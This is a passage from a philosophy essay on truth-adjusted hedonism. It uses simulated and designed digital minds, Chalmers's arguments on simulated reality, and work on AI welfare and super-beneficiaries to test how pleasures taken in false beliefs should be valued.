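1. Suppose physicists found that quarks and electrons were made of something more basic, namely bits processed by a computation. We would conclude that roses were ultimately made of bits, not that there were no roses.
2. Suppose beings outside space and time had created the physical world. Many people already believe something like this, and they still believe in roses.
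3. Suppose our minds were outside physical space and interacted with it, as Descartes held. There would still be roses for them to interact with.
4. Now suppose that all three were true, and that the creators had designed the computation as a simulation of a world. This is the situation of someone who has always lived in a simulation.

None of the first three discoveries would show that there were no roses, and Chalmers concludes that the combination wouldn't either. If Flora learned the truth, she should decide that her roses had a surprising underlying nature.

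Chalmers answers the objection that a simulated rose is only a simulation of a rose. He argues that any computation detailed enough to simulate the physical world could also underlie the physical world, whatever it runs on and whether or not someone designed it as a simulation. But the computation must be connected to someone's experiences in the right way, so a simulated garden that no mind ever perceived would be only a simulation.

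We can say all this without calling Flora's plants roses. Chalmers distinguishes Tucson, the city in Arizona, from the virtual Tucson that someone in a simulation would call by the same name. That person can think "I am in Tucson" and be right without ever having been near Arizona. Likewise, Flora's word "roses" refers to what we call virtual roses. The truth-adjusted rule has to assess her pleasure by what she is thinking about, so on this account her pleasure is worth 10 a day.

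A few of Flora's pleasures might still be false. A handout from a Collège de France (2023) colloquium quotes Chalmers as saying that the belief "that flowers are not digital" would be wrong for someone in a simulation. If 2 of Flora's 10 units of pleasure were taken in her roses not being digital, her day would be worth 8.2. Most gardeners probably never think about whether their flowers are digital.

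Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, argues that we should not take seriously the possibility that we live in a simulation. That argument doesn't affect Flora's score, because Flora lives in a simulation by stipulation.

### Whether a simulated garden has any space in it

In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a 2024 reply to critics of his book *Reality+*, Chalmers answers two philosophers who think that the beliefs of someone like Flora would be mostly false. Terry Horgan holds that we are directly acquainted with spatial properties and attribute them to the things around us. When Flora sees roses climbing a wall, she takes them to be spread out in space. Nothing in the computer is spread out in that way, so on Horgan's view her belief is false.

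Chalmers compares space with colour. Apples look as if they have a primitive redness on their surfaces. Science has found no such quality in them, but we are still right to call them red. Similarly, Flora's roses may be three feet apart even if they aren't in space as it appears to her, as long as something in the simulation plays the role of distance. Even outside simulations, space differs from how we seem to perceive it, since in physics it is relative and may not be fundamental.

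Christopher Peacocke objects that something can play the role of space without being space. He imagines a two-dimensional world of sounds in which each sound interacts only with others close to it in pitch. Pitch then plays part of the role of a spatial dimension, but it isn't one. Chalmers replies that the case changes if pitch also causes experiences of distance. He thinks that if we found out that one of the three dimensions we perceive had always been pitch, we would take this to be a discovery about what space is made of.

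This dispute creates a problem for truth-adjusted hedonists who side with Horgan. If Flora's pleasure is false because her garden lacks space as it appears to her, then pleasures in gardens outside simulations are true only if those gardens have space as it appears to us. Horgan thinks they do. But if physicists showed otherwise, it would follow that every gardener in history had a tenth of the benefit we thought. It seems better to say that the gardeners' pleasures were true all along, and this makes it hard to deny that Flora's is true too.

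Someone who can't decide between the two views could weight each by its probability. If Chalmers has a 50 per cent chance of being right, Flora's expected score is 5.5 a day.

### Otto's move

Otto's experiences may be exactly like Flora's, but Chalmers's argument gives a different result for him. Chalmers imagines that someone connected him to a simulation yesterday, in which he flies to Las Vegas and gambles at a casino, while he is really in a laboratory in Tucson. His belief that he is in Las Vegas is false because his idea of Las Vegas comes from the world where he has spent his life, and it still refers to the city there. Otto's thoughts about his garden likewise refer to the one outside the simulation, which he no longer tends, so his pleasure in tending it is worth 1 a day.

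This explains why counting Flora's pleasure as true does not excuse every deception. The tennis fan who shook hands with a lookalike was in Otto's position, because he was thinking of Roger Federer, whom he already knew about from television or newspapers. Flora has never known any other roses, so she cannot be mistaking hers for them.

It may still seem strange that the same garden, giving the same experiences, is worth ten times as much to Flora as to Otto, but a truth-adjusted hedonist can point out that Otto has lost something. Suppose he is pleased that an oak he planted years ago is thriving. He is thinking of a particular tree outside the simulation, which his makers may have cut down, whereas Flora has no such tree to lose.

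This is less convincing for general pleasures, such as enjoying having roses by the door, and it gets less convincing as time passes. If Otto stays in the simulation for fifty years and learns the names of many new plants, his word "rose" may gradually come to refer to virtual roses. His pleasure would then become true, and its worth would rise from 1 to 10 a day, although neither his garden nor his feelings had changed. A hedonist might accept that welfare depends on whether a wife's love is real, but find it hard to believe that welfare depends on when a word's reference changed. His pleasure in the oak would stay false however long he lived there.

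Suppose that Flora's makers had switched her on only yesterday, with apparent memories of forty years of gardening. Chalmers thinks that someone who came into existence recently, along with their simulated world, would have mostly true beliefs about the present and many false beliefs about the past. If Flora takes 6 units of pleasure in her roses' being in bloom and 4 in having grown them from seed, her day is worth 6 + 0.4, or 6.4. Otto, by contrast, remembers his first garden accurately but is wrong about the present.

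The simulation's makers might save on computing by simulating only Flora's immediate surroundings. She would be right about her garden but wrong about the rest of the world. Or they might interfere so that none of her plants ever died, and her pride in her skill would be based on a mistake. But Chalmers observes that an interfering god could cause the same mistake in a world that wasn't a simulation.

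### A real garden with mindless friends

Suppose Flora has neighbours who come to admire her roses. Chalmers thinks the word "friend", unlike "rose", refers to the same kind of thing in her world as in ours, so she has friends only if the people she meets have minds. They might be other digital minds connected to the same simulation, or the simulation might produce their minds, if computation is enough for consciousness.

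The other people in a simulation might also lack minds. Grace Helton, another of Chalmers's critics, argues that people who build simulations could have reasons to include only one mind in each. Doing so might use fewer resources, and it might be more ethical, because mindless characters cannot suffer. Chalmers replies that even if most simulations were like this, most simulated minds might still have company. One simulation with a billion minds contains a thousand times as many minds as a million simulations with one mind each.

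If pleasure in something false counts for a tenth of its amount, and Flora takes 6 units of pleasure in her garden and 4 in the affection of friends who have no minds, her day is worth 6.4. If all 10 units were pleasure in her friends, it would be worth 1. Chalmers thinks Truman, who unknowingly lives on a set among actors in the film *The Truman Show*, is more deeply deceived than someone who has always lived in a simulation. The truth-adjusted rule gives a matching result if Truman's greatest pleasure is his friends' affection, because his tables and chairs are real but the affection is an act.

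Some of Flora's pleasures in her friends could be true even if the friends were not conscious. If liking someone only requires thinking and behaving in certain ways, they may still like her. Her pleasure in being liked would then be true, though her pleasure in their enjoying the scent of the roses would be false.

Chalmers thinks the bad thing about this situation is not that Flora doesn't know her friends have minds. If she believed they had minds without good reason and happened to be right, she would be far better off than with mindless friends, and only a little worse off than if she knew. This favours adjusting the value of pleasure for truth rather than for knowledge.

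However, Chalmers concludes that the other minds themselves matter most, not anyone's beliefs about them. A truth-adjusted hedonist can't agree, because on that view Flora loses only in proportion to the pleasure she takes in her friends' having minds. If she is a solitary gardener who takes just 1 unit of pleasure a day in her neighbours' having minds, she loses 0.9 a day if they are mindless. Chalmers also thinks that most of the value of some people's lives might come from things like gardening or mathematics.

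The table gives each mind's score for a day with 10 units of pleasure, at n = 0.1. The last column shows what the scores would be if Horgan were right about space.

| Mind | Simulated gardens are real (Chalmers) | Simulated gardens are not real (Horgan) |
|---|---|---|
| Stella, pleased to be adored | 1 | 1 |
| Flora, pleased with her garden | 10 | 1 |
| Flora, 6 in her garden and 4 in friends who have minds | 10 | 4.6 |
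| Flora, 6 in her garden and 4 in friends who have none | 6.4 | 1 |
| Flora made yesterday, 6 in her garden and 4 in her past | 6.4 | 1 |
| Otto, pleased with his garden | 1 | 1 |

### A party in Smallville

Researchers have already built simple simulated worlds with artificial inhabitants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe Smallville, a simulated town where language agents perceive their surroundings and choose what to do through written descriptions. Its designers gave each agent a backstory with a job, relationships and goals. One agent's goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, so it invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there.

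Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a wide range of theories about the mind, combined with the leading theories of welfare, imply that some existing AI systems have welfare. They think language agents could have welfare without being conscious. A hedonist who thinks of pleasure as a feeling will find this hard to accept. It is easier to accept on Heathwood's account, which requires only that the agent wants the party for its own sake and believes it is taking place.

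If the agent is pleased about its party, its pleasure seems to be true. The party takes place in the only town the agent has ever lived in, just as Flora's roses grow in her only garden. The other residents are agents of the same kind, so if the host has enough of a mind to be pleased, its guests do too. But any pleasure the agent took in a friendship from before the simulation began would be false, because that friendship exists only in its backstory.

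The agent's case is harder than Flora's because its words come from a language model trained on text by people outside Smallville. When those people wrote about parties, they mostly meant events with food, music and bodies. If the agent's word "party" refers to events like those, the agent has never been to one, which makes it more like Otto. Chalmers's test depends on which world someone's ideas are anchored to, so it gives no clear result for an agent that has lived in one world and learned its language from another.

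### Very large pleasures

Digital minds might have far greater pleasures than ours. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They assume that suitably designed AI systems could be conscious, and describe several ways to build super-beneficiaries. Three of these directly affect the raw amount of pleasure a mind has.

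Digital minds could have more pleasure than we do partly because of their speed. Computer hardware runs far faster than neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than we do. A mind that ran 1,000 times faster would live through 1,000 subjective years in each calendar year, so at the same intensity it would have 1,000 times as much pleasure. This assumes, as they do, that we should measure a pleasure's duration by how long it lasts for the mind. Measured by an ordinary clock, its pleasures would last no longer than ours.

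A designer could also remove the limits on how much of a life is pleasant. We enjoy food less once we are no longer hungry, and boredom dulls almost everything we repeat. Shulman and Bostrom explain that pleasure evolved because it encouraged behaviour that led to offspring, not because it made our lives go well.

The more speculative proposal is to increase the intensity of pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances to reproduce, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could make pleasures as intense as the worst torments, and perhaps more so.

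Suppose a human life contains 100 units of pleasure, all of it true, and no pain. A version of Stella has 1,000 times as much pleasure, or 100,000 units, all of it false. At n = 0.1, her life is worth 10,000, as much as 100 human lives. Her life is worth the same as the human one only when n falls to 1/1,000. The table shows her welfare in human lives, with and without 15,000 units of pain, which the rule counts in full.

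| Discount factor (n) | No pain | With 15,000 units of pain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 850 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 350 |
| 0.1 | 100 | −50 |
| 0.01 | 10 | −140 |
| 0.001 | 1 | −149 |
| 0 | 0 | −150 |

A fractional discount does little to help people who find it absurd that one deluded machine could be better off than 100 contented human beings, since a larger or faster mind can always make up for the discount. Setting n at 0 removes the result, but it is open to Sumner's objection about comforting fantasies.

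The discount has a larger effect in the last column. As with the machine user who also had some pain, a factor of 0.1 makes a mostly pleasant life worse than nothing, and at this size it is as bad as 50 human lives are good. The smaller the discount factor, the more important it is to know whether such a mind suffers at all, and there is little evidence about that. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters. The respondents disagreed about whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive overall, though they leaned slightly towards thinking it would. Some worried about suffering during training.

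Most respondents also doubted that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds are likely or important, so these doubts are more striking.

Large totals could also come from large numbers of minds. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse a single mind that has enormous welfare with many minds whose welfare adds up. The truth-adjusted rule gives both the same total. A thousand Stellas with 100 units of false pleasure each are worth 10,000 together, the same as the single giant Stella, but each of their lives is worth only a tenth of a human life. Someone who thinks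 we should help the worst off first would help the thousand small Stellas before any contented human, and the giant Stella last.

The discount gives the makers a reason to provide their minds with true pleasures if they want those minds to do well. They could instead spend the same money on more false pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom say that, at low speeds, running a digital mind twice as fast costs about twice as much. Suppose that real objects for a mind's pleasures would cost c times as much as running the mind. For the same total, the makers could instead run it 1 + c times as fast and give it 1 + c times as much false pleasure. The real objects are the better purchase if c is less than 1/n − 1, which is 9 when n = 0.1.

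If Chalmers is right, the makers of Flora's garden could easily meet this condition by simulating the garden in enough detail for her roses to be real. If Horgan is right, they would have to give her a body and some land. On either view, friends could require more resources than the garden, since each would need a mind of its own.

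## Designed minds whose bliss involves no false belief

Designers could keep a mind's pleasures from being discounted for falsehood without giving it real gardens or friends. They could make it take pleasure only in things that must be true, or make it feel bliss without being pleased about anything. Truth-adjusted hedonism seems to count such pleasures in full, even if the mind is as cut off from the world as anyone on the experience machine.

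### Pleasure in one's own sensations

Suppose a digital mind called Mira always has a warm, glowing feeling because her makers stimulate whatever part of her produces it. She takes 10 units of pleasure a day in having the feeling. She has no opinion about where it comes from and wouldn't mind finding out. Her pleasure is in feeling the glow, and she is feeling it, so it is worth the full 10 a day even if pleasure taken in something false is multiplied by a discount factor (n) of 0.1. Stella's makers gave her the false belief that millions of people adore her, so the same amount of pleasure in being adored is worth only 1 a day.

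Mira, like the cheesecake lover who cares only about the taste, can't be deceived about what pleases her. On Feldman's account of pleasure, this is true of sensory pleasures in general, because a sensation is pleasant only if the person is pleased to be having it. Mira could still be mistaken if she took the glow for sunshine and was pleased to be sunbathing, but her makers can prevent this by giving her no idea of the sun.

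Pleasures like Mira's can make the machine life of 300 units worth more than the outside life of 100, even after the discount for false pleasures. People on the machine have experiences of eating, swimming and listening to music, and they may enjoy much of this for how it feels. Suppose 200 of the 300 units are pleasure in sensations, and the other 100 are pleasure in things like having written a great novel. The machine life is then worth 200 + 0.1 × 100 = 210, more than twice as much as the outside life. A harsher discount would still leave the machine life ahead, since it would be worth 200 even at n = 0.

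Truth-adjusted hedonists can reply that 200 is too high a figure for human beings. Someone swimming in the sea with her sister enjoys being there with her as well as the cold and the salt, and if the sea and the sister are simulated, some of her pleasure is false. But the makers of a designed mind choose what pleases it, so they could build one that enjoys only the cold and the salt.

If Feldman is wrong about the objects of pleasure, everyone could avoid the discount in this way. Leonard Katz, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005), suggests that we always enjoy activities, and that enjoying a fact is really enjoying thinking about it. This explains how Anscombe's rider can enjoy reflecting that she is riding without enjoying the ride. But it also implies that the deceived businessman enjoys thinking about his wife's love. He really is thinking about it, so there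 would be nothing to discount.

### Delight in arithmetic

Leo's makers designed him to take 10 units of pleasure a day in the fact that 2 + 2 = 4. His belief is necessarily true, so under truth-adjusted hedonism his pleasure is worth 10 a day wherever he is. The debate over whether Flora's simulated roses are real doesn't affect that value. His makers also don't have to do anything to make his belief true.

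Feldman allows pleasures of this kind. In his 2007 paper on happiness, he considers the worry that someone might be pleased about infinitely many things at once, which would leave their happiness without a definite total. He replies that people must be thinking of whatever they are pleased about, and a finite mind can't think of infinitely many things at once. Someone can be happy that every number has a successor, but that is only one thought.

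This limits Leo's pleasures, but the limit could be very high. If Leo could think about thirty sums at once and took pleasure of intensity 8 in each, his happiness at that moment would be 30 × 8 = 240. Feldman kept Bob from outscoring Phyllis by leaving out extrinsic pleasures, but that doesn't help here, because Leo's makers can have him take pleasure in each sum for its own sake.

One might object that Leo has only one pleasure. On some theories, statements that are true in exactly the same circumstances express the same proposition. All the truths of arithmetic would then be one proposition, and being pleased that 2 + 3 = 5 would be the same as being pleased that 2 + 2 = 4. Katz discusses a case that makes this hard to accept. Thomas Hobbes was delighted because he thought he had squared the circle, which is mathematically impossible. He could delight both in the supposed geometrical fact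 and in having discovered it, and as he turned from mathematics to his own cleverness, the first pleasure might shrink while the second grew. Both objects of his delight are impossible, so these theories would treat them as one proposition. If Hobbes nevertheless had two pleasures, Leo can have a separate pleasure in each of thirty necessary truths.

The truth-adjusted rule counts both of Hobbes's pleasures at a tenth and all of Leo's in full. Hobbes at least had the pleasure of working on geometry, but if Leo's pleasure is intense enough, Leo will be better off than any mistaken mathematician.

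Human beings rarely take much pleasure in things that could not be otherwise. Feldman gives the example of Lois, who looks at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum and thinks how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She wants not to be eaten and is sure that she won't be, but this doesn't please her, because she has never felt in danger. Most people take oxygen and gravity for granted in the same way, although Feldman says that some get joy from them. Leo's makers would only have to remove his tendency to take things for granted and, if *The Nature of Pleasure* is right that pleasure needs a feel, give his delight one.

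If a truth-adjusted hedonist says that Leo's pleasure in 2 + 2 = 4 has only a tenth of its full value because necessary truths don't put anyone in touch with the world, the same must hold for a mathematician's pleasure in a theorem she has just proved, since the theorem is also a necessary truth. Her pleasure seems to be better than Leo's because the theorem is more interesting or because she had to work for it, and neither reason has to do with whether the theorem is true.

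### Bliss about nothing

Suppose Nell's makers designed her to feel blissful without being pleased about anything. She isn't thinking about her bliss, or about anything else.

Feldman would say that Nell is impossible. He thinks all happiness consists of being pleased about something one is thinking about at the time. Katz argues that this is wrong even about ordinary people, who can enjoy a nap or be in a good mood without being pleased about anything in particular. In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Katz adds that psychologists agree with common sense about this, and that they also think a person's usual mood is a major part of how good they feel overall. Feldman can't ignore this, because he was offering a theory of well-being and not only an account of short-lived pleasures.

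The idea that happiness might not be about anything is old. Berkovski quotes a footnote by William Paley, an eighteenth-century hedonist, who guessed that happiness was a state of the nervous system, perhaps in the heart, the diaphragm or the upper end of the stomach. Paley thought this state differed from particular pleasures because it did not refer to any particular object of enjoyment.

Katz also cites experiments in which people saw a photograph of a smiling face without being aware of it and then tasted a drink. They liked the drink better than they otherwise would have. He thinks the face produced a pleasant feeling, which unconscious processes attached to the drink because it came next. Feldman could reply that the face made the participants readier to take pleasure in the drink. This is better than saying they were pleased about the face without knowing it, which conflicts with his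 claim that people must be thinking about what pleases them.

One of Feldman's own examples is also awkward for him. Susan, a graduate student in philosophy, wants a job at Stanford and is fairly sure she won't get one. Her counsellor tries and fails to change her beliefs, then her desires. He finally prescribes a drug that simply improves her mood, and she becomes much happier. Feldman uses the case against the philosopher Wayne Davis, who thinks happiness consists in believing that things are as you want them to be. Davis suggests that the drug would make Susan want the weather or the flowers to be just as they are. Feldman replies that she might be in a better mood without thinking any new and happier thoughts.

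If Susan has no new thoughts, what is she pleased about? Feldman can answer that she was already thinking about the weather and now enjoys it. This may be true of Susan, but it would not apply to someone who sat on a bench, cheerful and thinking about nothing.

If objectless pleasures exist, the truth-adjusted rule does not settle their value. The rule depends on whether a pleasure's object obtains, and Nell's pleasure has no object. We could count it in full, discount it like a false pleasure, or give it no value. Suppose a cheerful woman has 20 units of pleasure a day, of which 12 are just her good mood and 8 are pleasure in things that are so. The table compares her day, at n = 0.1, with a life like Nell's that contains 300 units of objectless bliss.

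| Value of objectless pleasure | Cheerful woman's day | Nell's life |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 20 | 300 |
| Discounted | 9.2 | 30 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

Giving objectless pleasure no value is closest to Feldman's theory, in which only pleasure about something counts as pleasure. But then the cheerful woman gets nothing from her good mood, and a drug user gets nothing from euphoria that isn't about anything. The same reasoning about pain implies that when people wake up with a feeling of dread that isn't about anything, the dread is not bad for them. This is much harder to believe than that Nell's life is worthless.

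Discounting objectless pleasure would at least give the cheerful woman's good mood some value, but it is hard to see why the mood should lose nine-tenths of its value when she hasn't made any mistake. Susan could also make her new cheerfulness ten times more valuable by looking at some flowers and being pleased about them instead, even if she felt no better.

Counting objectless pleasure at full value fits best with the idea that a pleasure loses value when the person is wrong about something, but it has an odd result. Suppose Stella's makers erased her belief that she has admirers but kept her just as blissful. Her bliss would no longer be about anything, so its value would rise from 1 to 10 a day. A pill that made the businessman forget about love and feel good would also benefit him. Truth-adjusted hedonists could say that this is no stranger than a drug being good for Susan, since neither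 person would be under any illusion. But I think most readers would hesitate to accept this, because the businessman would be no closer to having what he wanted.

Some pleasures may go completely unnoticed. Bramble (2019) argues in *Unknown pleasures* that attitudinal theories of sensory pleasure cannot account for pleasures that people are unaware of at the time, and that replies by Feldman and Heathwood fail. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had a patient who lost his sense of smell and only then realised how much smells had added to his enjoyment of people, books and the spring. If he had been enjoying the smells without noticing, a maker could give a mind background pleasure that it never noticed. Such a mind would have no belief about that pleasure that could be false.

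### Minds too simple to be mistaken

Nell could be as intelligent as we are, apart from her bliss, but other minds may be unable to take pleasure in states of affairs because they cannot think about them. L. W. Sumner raised this objection to Feldman's theory, citing infants and animals. A baby at the breast seems to enjoy itself, but it probably has no thought like "I am now being fed".

According to Katz, Feldman replies that young children and animals do have attitudinal pleasure. Katz finds this hard to believe, because they would need to be able to represent states of affairs or think about themselves. He finds it more natural to say that babies enjoy suckling and puppies enjoy prancing about. These are activities, and a puppy can enjoy prancing without thinking that it is prancing.

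The disagreement affects how the truth-adjusted rule applies to very simple minds. Suppose a hungry baby sucks happily on a dummy. If the baby is pleased that it is being fed, its pleasure is false and worth a tenth as much as an equal pleasure at the breast. If it just enjoys sucking, its pleasure keeps its full value. The second description seems right for a very young baby, and parents would be puzzled to hear that a dummy does their child so little good. On Katz's view, then, the simplest minds can't have false pleasures, and a designer could avoid the discount by building a mind no more sophisticated than a newborn's.

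Bennett Helm, by contrast, thinks that pleasures and pains are "felt evaluations", which depend on a larger pattern of emotions, motives and judgments about what matters. A mind built to feel only bliss would lack this pattern, so on his theory it couldn't have pleasure. This would resolve the cases of both Nell and the newborn-like mind.

But Katz points out that Helm's theory also makes a kitten's pain depend on the kitten's concern for its own body. He considers a dying man who no longer cares about his body and wants only a quick death. On Helm's theory, Katz argues, nothing could hurt this man in the ordinary way, so he would not need morphine. It is better to accept that a mind can feel good or bad without caring about much else, even if this means that blissful minds are easy to make.

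### A penalty for error

The truth-adjusted rule penalises pleasure taken in error but adds no penalty for artificial pleasure. Stella and Mira both owe their bliss entirely to their makers, and neither has contact with other people. Stella's pleasure is worth a tenth as much as Mira's only because Stella has a false belief.

People who reject the experience machine for Nozick's reasons will see this as a defect. Mira does nothing, has hardly any character, and knows nothing but a feeling her makers chose for her. If these are good reasons to refuse to plug in, they are also good reasons not to want to be Mira. The rule therefore leaves out much of what worries people about the machine.

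A truth-adjusted hedonist can answer that the rule was meant for people like the businessman, who takes pleasure in a love his wife doesn't feel, whereas Mira takes pleasure in a feeling she does have. Learning everything about his situation would devastate him, but Mira would go on enjoying her glow if she learned everything about hers. Someone who enjoys a hot bath is also pleased with a feeling, and few people would think the pleasure worth less if an electric heater, or an electrode, had produced the same warmth.

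The defender can add that we can pity Mira and still think she is well off. We may pity her because we imagine how bored we would be, but her makers ensured that she isn't bored. We may also find something undignified about her life, or think her makers should have created someone who could love people and learn things. Those could be good reasons not to create Mira, even if her life is very good for her.

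I find this answer convincing if false pleasures are discounted because the people who have them haven't got what they want. Mira wants the glow and has it, and Leo wants 2 + 2 to be 4, which it is. But if false pleasures are discounted because contact with reality is good for people, the answer fails, since Mira and Leo have hardly more contact with reality than Stella. So whether the verdict on Mira is a defect depends on why falsehood was supposed to matter.

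A truth-adjusted hedonist could discount Mira's pleasure for error if the pleasure itself represented something about the world. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposes that pleasure is a way of sensing, sometimes mistakenly, that more of our desires are being satisfied. On this view, Mira's steady bliss would be mistaken, since nothing is improving for her. The same would be true of Leo and Nell, but also of Susan, whose mood improved while her desires remained as unsatisfied as before. The discount would therefore apply to the good that antidepressants do. Katz adds that neuroscience provides very little evidence for Schroeder's view.

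A hedonist could instead adjust the value of a pleasure by how much its object deserves to please us, which might lower the value of pleasure in a glow or a simple sum. But that is a different theory, and the adjustment would not depend on Mira's beliefs.

### The desire machine

Theories that base welfare on desire face a similar problem. Forrester (2024), in *The desire machine*, imagines a machine that performs minor brain surgery, after which you want everything that happens. You return to your ordinary life and are never frustrated again. You also stop trying to change anything, because things are already as you want them, and you sink into a "pitiable lethargy".

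The experience machine simulates a world to match your desires, while the desire machine changes your desires to match the world. If welfare consists in getting what you want, the experience machine is bad for you because you don't really get it, but the desire machine should be very good for you. Forrester thinks the second conclusion is clearly wrong, and notes that hedonists face the same problem, since people who leave the desire machine also enjoy their lives more.

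Adjusting for truth doesn't help hedonists object to the desire machine. Suppose a woman has 100 units of true pleasure in her life now and would have 300 if she used the machine. She would be pleased about real events that she knew had happened, so the truth-adjusted rule would count all 300. If she instead took 300 units of pleasure in false things on the experience machine, the rule would count them as 30. So if both machines are bad for people, the rule explains only why the experience machine is.

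Forrester shows how a desire theorist could be led into the machine by small steps. Suppose you could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. The desire for woodworking seems better, since you are more likely to satisfy it. But if desires that are easy to satisfy are better, desires that the world has already satisfied are better still. Truth-adjusted hedonists could be led to Leo in much the same way. If it is better to take pleasure in things that are probably true, it seems best to take pleasure in things that couldn't be false.

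One reply is that new desires should fit with the ones you already have. It might be rational to change your desires only if this made them more coherent, for example by removing one that conflicted with the others. Coming to want everything that happens, as you would in the machine, would be too sudden a change. *The Desire Machine* gives several objections to this reply. An adult's desires are not a more coherent version of the ones they had at five, but there was nothing wrong with growing up. Someone with no desires would be perfectly coherent. And the reply shows at most that you shouldn't enter the machine, not that you would be worse off if you did.

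The coherence reply is even weaker for designed minds. A woman who enters the desire machine abandons her earlier projects, and we can complain on behalf of her earlier self. But Leo has delighted in arithmetic since his makers switched him on. Nobody has taken anything from him, and he has no earlier desires that could conflict with his present ones.

Forrester's own solution gives satisfied desires more weight when they are fitting, meaning their objects are worth wanting. People who leave the desire machine want every injustice that occurs and want things to stay as they are. Such desires are unfitting, so satisfying them adds little to welfare, and a person can be worse off even though more of their desires are satisfied. Forrester admits that this gives up the idea that only your own desires determine what is good for you.

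But Forrester also thinks that what is fitting depends on who you are. It is fitting for a dog to want dog food, though not for its owner. This seems sensible for animals, but it could also make the blissful minds' desires fitting. If dog food is worth wanting for a dog because of the kind of creature it is, someone could argue that a glow is worth wanting for Mira because of the kind of creature her makers designed her to be. To exclude her, Forrester would need a standard of what is worth wanting that a designer couldn't meet just by choosing the creature's nature.
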